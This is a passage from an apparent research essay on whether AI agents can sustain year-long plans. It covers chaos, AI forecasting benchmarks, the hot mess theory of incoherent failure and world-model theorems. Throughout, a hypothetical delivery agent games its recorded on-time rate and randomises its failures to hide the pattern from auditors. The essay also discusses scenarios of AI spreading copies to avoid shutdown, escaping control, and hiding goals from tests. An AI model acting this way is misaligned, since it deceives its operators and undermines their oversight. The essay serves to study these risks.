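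An agent may also be able to reduce the growth rate λ, which helps far more than better measurement. Halving λ doubles the horizon. Professional pinball players, for example, catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it there, so it spends little time among the disks, where its path is chaotic. The delivery agent could likewise sign fixed-price fuel contracts and avoid routes through cities with frequent strikes.

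Steering requires frequent measurements, actions whose effects the agent understands, and time for those actions to work. The agent can correct delivery routes every day, but if a warehouse takes nine months to build, the first evidence about its location arrives after most of the money has been spent. For that decision τ is at least nine months, so the agent must again make a long forecast.

Steering does not by itself refute Barak and Edelman either, because people with short-term AI can steer too. The firm with the human chief executive can check its routes just as often. An AI system would gain an advantage mainly if it could react faster, or control more parts of the business at once, than an organisation in which people have to approve important decisions.

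### Plans that end before prediction fails

One commenter accepted most of what Barak and Edelman say about long plans, but replied that a superintelligent system with no advantage at long horizons would choose short plans in areas where it did have one. The commenter imagined a system that uses its engineering skill to break into computer networks and spread copies of itself, after which people could no longer shut it down. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also accepts that chaos limits what such a system could do, but argues that those limits would not stop it from outsmarting people and taking over.

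This reply weakens their reassurance about catastrophe, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that a system could pursue a plan through a year of changes. The danger then depends on whether the short plan leaves people unable to stop the system. If they can still shut down its copies a month later, the system needs a longer plan. Barak expects defenders to have powerful AI tools too, and to race attackers to find the same security holes. Kosoy doubts that people could always tell short-term systems what to do. A firm can ask its AI to write secure code, but a formal proof that the code is secure covers only the threats included in the proof's model, and an attacker may exploit the hardware. She adds that there is no clear way to verify that biological security measures work.

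### How well AI systems now forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many human activities have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random. They think people already perform close to this limit in some areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. However, they are unsure how much allowance to make for small, well-known human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are too high or too low.

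In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) later looked for agreement with people who expect much faster progress. They expect AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but still to fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 because of rare, awkward cases. That statement is about reliability, and the paper's abstract does not withdraw the earlier prediction about forecasting.

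When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by between 9 and 20 points a question in four comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

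Other comparisons give similar results, though each has weaknesses. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical methods to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It also suggests that some AI systems may largely repeat prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but these criticisms are fair. The reply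 also said that Metaculus's professionals still led by a large margin, but the 2026 results have since made that point out of date.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But he changed his mind within a year and now thinks AI systems are close to human performance.

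Parity between AI systems and human forecasters is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. If people were already near the limit, AI systems should catch up and then stop improving, but a system that was about to overtake people would also have to match them first. Two findings suggest that forecasters should be cautious about declaring a limit. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, so most people had been well short of the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* calculates that top forecasters have already removed three times as much uncertainty about world events as a simple estimate based on sport implies there was in total.

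Even if AI forecasts never become more accurate than the best human ones, they are far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. The delivery agent could get expert forecasts for thousands of decisions that a human executive would have to make by instinct. But people can buy the same forecasts, as in the situation Barak and Edelman describe. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's work, cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

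All these results concern fairly short horizons. The questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over years. Someone who works for an AI forecasting company told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better over those longer periods.

The tests also measure how well a system predicts what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress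 in AI, possibly because they start from how often something happened in the past and adjust only slightly. That method works badly when a field is changing quickly, and it might also work badly in a world that an AI system had transformed.

The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effects. The delivery agent would need to forecast the effects of buying the rival courier before deciding whether to do so, but it could not restore last year's network and try again.

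## The view that failures would be incoherent rather than purposeful

The first two views assume that the delivery agent spends its year trying to raise the recorded on-time rate, and they differ on how far it would get. On the third view, it probably would not keep trying. An agent facing problems beyond its abilities might stop deliveries to a village in February, send twice as many vans there in March, and rewrite the routing software in June with no benefit to anyone, including itself. Over a year, such actions could ruin the company without being part of a plan.

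### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, named this view the hot mess theory. It holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He argues that the usual story of AI catastrophe assumes "supercoherence", meaning behaviour far more coherent than that of any person or institution. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and they sabotage themselves. He observed that when language models misbehaved, they did ill-conceived things that could change with the wording of the prompt, and almost never pursued a clear rival goal. He also thinks that more complex systems are harder to hold to one goal.

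To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. (One person both helped with the list and ranked it.) Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

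Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. They may also have rated cleverer creatures as less coherent because they could not follow what those creatures were doing. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but much harder to understand.

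Even if the theory is right, an incoherent system could be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with 100 units of capability that applies half of them coherently has 50 effective units, while one with 1,000 units that applies only a fifth has 200. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, therefore recommends asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings. One reply in the online discussion of the essay points out that the reassuring conclusion also requires that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is more coherent, yet people have driven many species to extinction without planning to.

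### Splitting error into two parts

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later turned the theory into an experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and split their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual results spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both quantities summed over all the questions in a test:

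error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results scatter around the right answer.

Suppose the right answer is 0. One system always answers 3, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its squared error is 9. Another system's answers average 1 with a variance of 8, so its average squared error is 1 + 8, also 9. The two systems are equally inaccurate, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 8/9 for the second. Hägele and colleagues compare the first kind of failure to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident.

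Multiple-choice questions need a different version of the formula, because nobody can average answers A and C. Each model instead gave a probability for every option, and Hägele and colleagues used the decomposition

E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)].

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is a type of average over all runs. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right replaces bias², and the second replaces variance. Two other ways of separating bias from variance gave similar results.

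### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and general knowledge questions from the MMLU test, fixed real software problems from SWE-bench, and responded to questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question and stopped each coding attempt after 250 messages or one hour.

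Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the coding tasks, with the number of actions. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Difficulty could explain part of the rise, because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

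The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

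In a separate experiment, they trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moves step by step towards the lowest point of

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which describes a bowl in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. They then started each model from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps using only its own predictions. As the models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

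That conclusion needs care because "variance" has a different meaning in this experiment. Each model always chose its most probable next step, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance is between starting points and does not mean that a model wavered between goals.

Averaging several answers can reduce error-incoherence. If the second system in the numerical example averages eight independent answers, its variance falls from 8 to 1 and its error from 9 to 2. Averaging doesn't help the system that always answers 3. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions. Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, also reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

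They add that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually cannot return to the starting point and try again. But the delivery agent can still draft eight plans and compare them before it signs a contract. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such checks into their agents, and the checks would also make a misaligned agent's plans more consistent.

### Whether the measure captures incoherence

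RobertM (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that the Anthropic paper defines incoherence in a technical sense and then draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense.

In the coding tasks, high bias need not mean that a model has a wrong goal. Each task has automatic tests, and a model may pass a given test in some runs and fail it in others. If it passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, Hägele and colleagues' formulas give an error of 1 − p, a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p) for that test. Error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore equal to p, the pass rate. A test that the model never passes counts entirely as bias, even if the model fails only because the problem is too hard. RobertM makes a related point about the optimiser experiment, where the smallest models had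 a large bias because they lacked ability.

By the formula, a lower pass rate on a single test means lower error-incoherence, so the rise on longer tasks was not inevitable. This also answers one dismissive comment on the paper, that harder tasks obviously produce more random mistakes.

Suppose someone scores the delivery agent the same way, on whether each of ten villages gets its parcels on time. In every run, the agent skips one village to protect the recorded rate. If it always skips the most remote one, its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks a village at random to hide the pattern from auditors, each village gets its parcels in nine runs out of ten and error-incoherence is 0.9. The agent pursues the same goal with the same success in both cases. An honest agent with a faulty map, which always fails to reach the same village, would also score 0. An investigator can therefore use error-incoherence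 to see whether the same villages miss out each time, but can learn very little from it about why.

Randomness can even be the best strategy. Another commenter on RobertM's essay notes that the best players of many games vary their moves so that opponents cannot predict them, and the measure could count this as incoherence. A misaligned agent facing inspectors has the same reason to be unpredictable.

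One of the paper's authors replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence". The blog post originally included the claim "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", which has been replaced with the narrower claim that larger models' errors will not necessarily be more coherent.

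The reply also distinguishes consistency between runs from consistency within a single run, which the paper did not study. An argument about year-long plans depends on consistency within a run. The delivery agent might settle on a goal in January because of an accident in the wording of its instructions, then pursue it until December. If the company could rerun the year thirty times, it might see thirty different goals and very high error-incoherence, even though each year would contain a coherent plan.

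There are two reasons not to dismiss the measure on these grounds. First, if trivial details can decide an agent's goal at the start, other trivial details might change it later. A commenter defending the paper similarly argues that a system that picked its goals at random would probably pick a new one whenever it lost track of what it had been doing the day before. Second, variation between runs matters directly when a company uses many copies of one model, because copies with different goals would find it hard to cooperate on a scheme.

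### Why longer attempts might scatter

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the comparison between longer and shorter attempts does not show that long reasoning makes models less consistent, an objection that applies even if the measure is sound. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can do so for nearly any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model gave them.

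This weakens the claim about how models work more than it weakens the prediction about long plans. An agent running a delivery network can make many more plausible mistakes than one answering a multiple-choice question. If reasoning at length lets an agent justify more of those mistakes, the ones it makes may be inconsistent in practice, whatever the explanation.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but separates three possible causes. A model may lose track of important information it read much earlier, it may fail to look for information it needs, or it may understand the situation and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The essay predicts that the first cause is the main one. It proposes repeating the failed tasks with the important information placed just before the decision, and then with an explicit prompt to ask for missing information.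 Failures that persisted after both changes would suggest wrong values. The essay reports no results. If reminders removed most of the inconsistency, better memory could make a misaligned agent more coherent, and companies are already trying to improve memory for ordinary work.

### From test errors to a year-long plan

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They present their results as one piece of evidence for this, but how well the results support it depends on several further steps in the argument.

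One difficulty is that bias, the systematic part of a model's error, can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of the total. If total error grows from 10 to 40 while the share due to variance grows from 50 to 80 per cent, bias² rises from 5 to 8. On GPQA, bias and variance were both higher on questions that took longer, but variance rose faster. Variance's share can also be high when there is very little error. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why anyone should find its high error-incoherence reassuring.

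The evidence about larger models is weaker than the evidence about longer tasks. RobertM points out that in the Gemma 3 results, error-incoherence fell as models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. The other evidence that more intelligent systems are often less coherent comes from the optimiser experiment and Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey. A commenter on RobertM's essay thinks the survey question confused having one simple goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat does well on the first measure, while a capable agent with many complicated goals does badly on it even if those goals never conflict. The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

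The commenter who defends the paper still finds some evidence in it against Soares's sharp left turn, in which skills carry over to new situations but alignment does not. A highly skilled system with a settled wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it has the skill to achieve that goal. If capable models mostly fail in scattered ways, and if they learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably, a sharp left turn becomes somewhat less likely. The commenter considers this extremely weak evidence, which seems about right. The tests would also miss a system that hides its goal, and RobertM objects that the paper rules out such systems by assumption. In principle, a system like this would show up as bias, since it would produce the same unwanted outcome every time, but only in situations where it had something to gain, and it would gain nothing on a science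 quiz.

The tasks were also very different from long-horizon plans. Each had a known correct result, which is needed to calculate bias, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. Answering a quiz question doesn't change the environment. A coding agent does change the files it works on, but every attempt began with a fresh copy and lasted an hour at most. No model had to deal with the results of its decisions as it would in a simulated business that runs for months. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks.

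The most serious limitation for the delivery agent is one that Hägele and colleagues raise themselves. They divide bias further:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part of the bias is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The second, bias_spec, is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe bias_spec was negligible in their tasks, since a correct answer to a science question is what the examiner wants. They worry that where developers have specified the target badly, bias_spec will dominate as models become more capable and the other sources of error shrink towards zero. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

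If the company trained its agent to maximise the recorded on-time rate, the agent's misalignment is of this second kind. More training on the same target would make the agent's work less erratic but would not correct the target. The hot mess theory is more reassuring about goals that nobody rewarded, such as a desire to avoid being switched off, unless the agent also found that staying switched on helped the recorded rate.

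## Must a capable agent's world model survive the change?

To keep raising the recorded on-time rate in a network it has reorganised, the delivery agent has to predict what its actions will do there. If its world model fits only the old network, the agent could keep its goal and still fail. According to several theorems proved since 2024, an agent cannot do well across a wide range of conditions, or at a wide range of long tasks, without knowing a good deal about how its environment works. The theorems don't establish whether any particular system has that knowledge or would keep it up to date.

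Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and systems that generate video. Even a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, can implicitly contain a model. The theorems are about implicit models. They establish that someone who observed the agent's choices in enough situations could reconstruct a model from them. The agent need not store that model in a separate component or consult it when it plans.

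### Adapting to many shifts takes causal knowledge

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a single decision. The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect, such as rain, traffic and fuel prices. A researcher changes some of these variables, tells the agent what has changed, and sees what it decides without further training. The agent's regret, written δ, is how much worse it does than the best possible policy.

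If the regret is at most a small δ for every change in a large set, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while it is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

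A small example, adapted from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the delivery agent guesses each morning whether the ring road will be clear, and scores a point if it is right. On rainy days the road is clear with probability 0.7, but the researcher does not know this. The researcher tells the agent that it will rain with probability q and that otherwise roadworks will close the road. The chance of a clear road is then 0.7q, so an optimal agent guesses "clear" only if 0.7q is more than 0.5, or when q is above 5/7. The researcher varies q, finds that the guess changes at 5/7, and calculates the probability of a clear road on a rainy day as 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. Similar experiments on other variables show which of them affect the traffic and by how much.

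*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an online summary of the paper, explains that to control its score whatever happens, an agent must know how the immediate causes of the score affect it, what affects those causes, and so on back along the causal chain. The model therefore covers only things that influence the score. An agent that pursues the recorded delivery rate may not need to know whether parcels reach the door, unless undelivered parcels cause complaints that lead managers to change how they record deliveries.

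The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and the best decision must depend on the circumstances, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. The researcher also tells the agent about each change. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment and must make good decisions there without trying things out first. They point out that an agent that can cope without being told must know at least as much as one that is told, but their proof does not show how it would discover the change.

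### When the agent's decision changes the environment

The most important assumption for the delivery agent is that the task is "unmediated", meaning that the agent's decision does not affect anything else in the environment that affects its score. Guessing whether the ring road will be clear is unmediated, because the guess has no effect on traffic. Paying drivers a bonus for early scans is not, because the bonus changes the drivers' behaviour, which changes the recorded rate. The 2024 theorem therefore does not cover self-induced distribution shift. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to other tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

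In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved an extension of this kind for agents such as a factory robot that moves through a plant and transforms the products it handles. In their workshop paper, they reconstruct the causal model from an agent that chooses the best possible policy after every change in the set, and they assume that the direct effects of the agent's own decision are already known. For the delivery agent, an investigator would need a correct account of how drivers respond to the bonus before reconstructing the rest of the network, but that response is one of the things the investigator would most want to test. A short early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), describes the case of agents that are good but not perfect as work in progress.

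Even in this extension, where the agent affects its environment, the researcher imposes each shift from outside and the agent responds to it. In the examples with several agents, the method also gives every other agent a fixed policy, whereas a real rival might change its prices when the delivery agent signs a new contract. The extension makes it more plausible that a robust agent must understand the consequences of its actions, but it does not cover an agent that has to discover, unprompted, that its own actions have changed the rules.

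Richens and Everitt also draw a less encouraging conclusion, which supports people who stress the limits of prediction. If an agent's training data fit two causal accounts equally well, the agent cannot learn from them which is correct, however capable it is. The delivery company's old records show that scans and deliveries went together. This fits an account in which drivers scan parcels because they have delivered them, and also one in which drivers scan whenever it benefits them, which used to be at the door. The two accounts give the same predictions until somebody introduces the bonus. An agent that knows how people generally respond to pay might still make a good guess. It could also try the bonus in one town and count the complaints.

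### Working out which rule has changed

An agent can reason about how its environment might have changed without being told. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes a method in which the agent assigns a probability to each combination of environment state and possible shift. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

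Suppose the delivery agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that drivers have started to scan parcels early. Customers complain about 2 per cent of scanned parcels under the old practice, and would complain about 20 per cent if drivers scanned early. After one complaint about a parcel chosen at random, the probability of early scanning rises to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53.

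A second complaint would raise it to about 0.92. The agent can learn quickly in this case because it looks at complaints. If it looked only at the recorded rate, it might conclude that drivers had become faster.

The paper's main result is that, even when the agent is uncertain about the shift, the value of the best plan as a function of the agent's beliefs is still a convex surface made of flat pieces. Standard planning methods rely on this property, so an agent can plan while it is still working out what has changed, at least over a finite horizon. But it must start with a causal model and a set of possible shifts. If the real shift isn't in that set, the agent will never find it by updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

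Some shifts also look identical to each other at first. The paper gives the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads three-quarters of the time. Something may be turning half the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both produce the same results now. But if the coin itself later became biased, so that it would land heads 80 per cent of the time without interference, the result would be 90 per cent heads under the first account and 60 per cent under the second. An agent could choose the wrong account, make accurate predictions for months, and then fail after the next change.

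### Long tasks and accurate predictions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question through long tasks instead of shifts. It considers an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals. The depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, is the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.05 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent succeeds at least 76 per cent of the time.

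To find out what such an agent knows, a researcher gives it a choice between two goals. For example, the delivery agent can aim for at most k of the next 50 vans from a depot to arrive before noon, or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of them. If each van arrives before noon with probability 0.7, about 35 will. A capable agent chooses "more than k" when k is well below 35 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The researcher finds the k at which the agent switches and divides it by 50 to estimate the probability. Deeper goals, which involve more vans, give a more precise estimate.

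Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error is at most about 0.10 for a depth of 50, a failure rate of 0.05 and a true probability of 0.5. It shrinks as the goals get deeper, even if the agent fails often. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can reconstruct anything useful about these probabilities from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. This supports part of the case that capability carries over, because an agent cannot be good at a wide range of long tasks by reflex alone.

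The bound is weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the same formula allows an error of about 0.02, so an agent could meet the standard while behaving as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues note that capable agents need not learn low-probability transitions. A plan to escape human control might depend on such a transition, for example a routine audit leading to a shutdown.

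The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that chooses partly at random must still learn about its environment if its failure rate is below one half, though its choices reveal less. With the same failure rate and true probability as before, the error for partly random choices is at most about 0.18 at depth 51. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

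Both results still assume that the rules of the environment never change. This assumption is common in the field, and Zhu likewise keeps the environment fixed within each episode of an agent's work. As in the earlier delivery example, one can sometimes describe a changing rule as a fixed one by including more in the state, such as the date. The theorems still would not apply, because they also require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and no agent can return to an earlier date. Describing the state by drivers' incentives could work better, but only if the agent could restore the old incentives and behaviour. An irreversible action, such as selling the only site suitable for a warehouse, violates this requirement however one describes the state.

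### Accurate in places

An agent may also be competent without understanding its whole environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly. Success on a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting an order form, and an agent can be wrong about much of the rest without failing.

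They therefore test one transition at a time. For a given action in a given state, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the probability of one particular result. If the agent's choices between these goals fit the true probability closely enough, they certify that transition. For certified transitions, with a failure rate below one half, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

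For the same values as before, n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, the first term is about 0.011 and the second about 0.014. The error is at most about 0.025, roughly a quarter of the bound from Richens and colleagues' formula. The improvement is smaller for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound is about 0.011, so even a certified agent could behave as if the event never happened.

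Lu and colleagues illustrate the result in a simulated maze with 625 cells. Their agents explored at random, estimated the maze's rules from what they had seen, and planned routes using those estimates. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently found the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the same agent wandered and often got stuck in a loop.

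This matters for an agent that changes its environment, because the change may make different steps critical. The delivery agent might know its old carriers extremely well but know very little about hiring drivers, which had never mattered. If its new contracts cause those carriers to leave, the whole plan will depend on hiring drivers, and people couldn't tell from the agent's record in the old network how little it knows about that.

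Lu and colleagues also prove an impossibility result: for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Because the proof allows the goal to be as deep as necessary, it does not show that the agent would fail on a plan of practical depth. The proof also covers only agents whose choices are fully determined by the goal and the current state, so it does not apply to agents that use a record of past events, as most agents built on language models do.

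The certification method also has a practical limitation: the researcher needs to know the true probability or have a very good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, logs or targeted measurements. After a reorganisation the old logs are out of date, so the researcher faces much the same problem as the agent. Lu and colleagues add that when an agent fails, a researcher cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether its world model was wrong or it planned badly with a correct one.

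### Why competence has to come first

All five results that link competence to an accurate model start with an agent that is already competent across some range of shifts or goals, and conclude that it must have an accurate model of what matters in that range. Similarly, a taxi driver who can reach any address in a city, whatever roads are closed, must know the streets, but this does not help a passenger decide whether a particular driver knows them.

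If the delivery agent would stay competent in its reorganised network, we can infer that its world model would survive the change, but whether it would stay competent is the point in dispute. An investigator can also use the theorems in reverse. If the agent is found to have a badly wrong model of how drivers now respond to pay, the theorems imply that it will do badly on at least some of the goals that depend on those drivers.

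Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that good performance can easily be mistaken for an accurate world model. They trained networks of the kind behind language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained many streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. When the researchers forced the networks to take detours at a rate of 1 per cent, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds for networks trained on efficient routes. Networks trained on random journeys coped much better, probably because they had seen more of the city. An agent that learned from the records of a well-run delivery service could have the same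 weakness as the networks trained on efficient routes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and its predictions were extremely accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different groups of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the mechanics that would let it handle a new problem.

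Later work suggests that this failure was avoidable. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu and colleagues changed how such a network represents positions, trained it with noisy inputs, and gave it only the most recent part of each orbit. It then developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. When given more of each orbit, it fitted ellipses instead, which is accurate as long as nothing disturbs the planets. Both solutions predicted ordinary orbits well, so the difference between them mattered only for questions other than predicting those orbits.

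These experiments do not contradict the theorems, because the navigation networks were not competent when conditions changed. They show that high accuracy under ordinary conditions is poor evidence that an agent's world model would survive a change. They are much weaker evidence about current agents, because the networks were small, each learned a single task, and none could look at a map, write a simulation or learn from the first detour before it met the second.

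### Learning new rules by acting

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning directly. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a game by trying everything scores low. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent at release.

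Scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its chosen actions. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher score comes from one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the material it can attend to at once. A game can involve a long series of actions, and a player that loses track of what it has tried must discover the same rule again.

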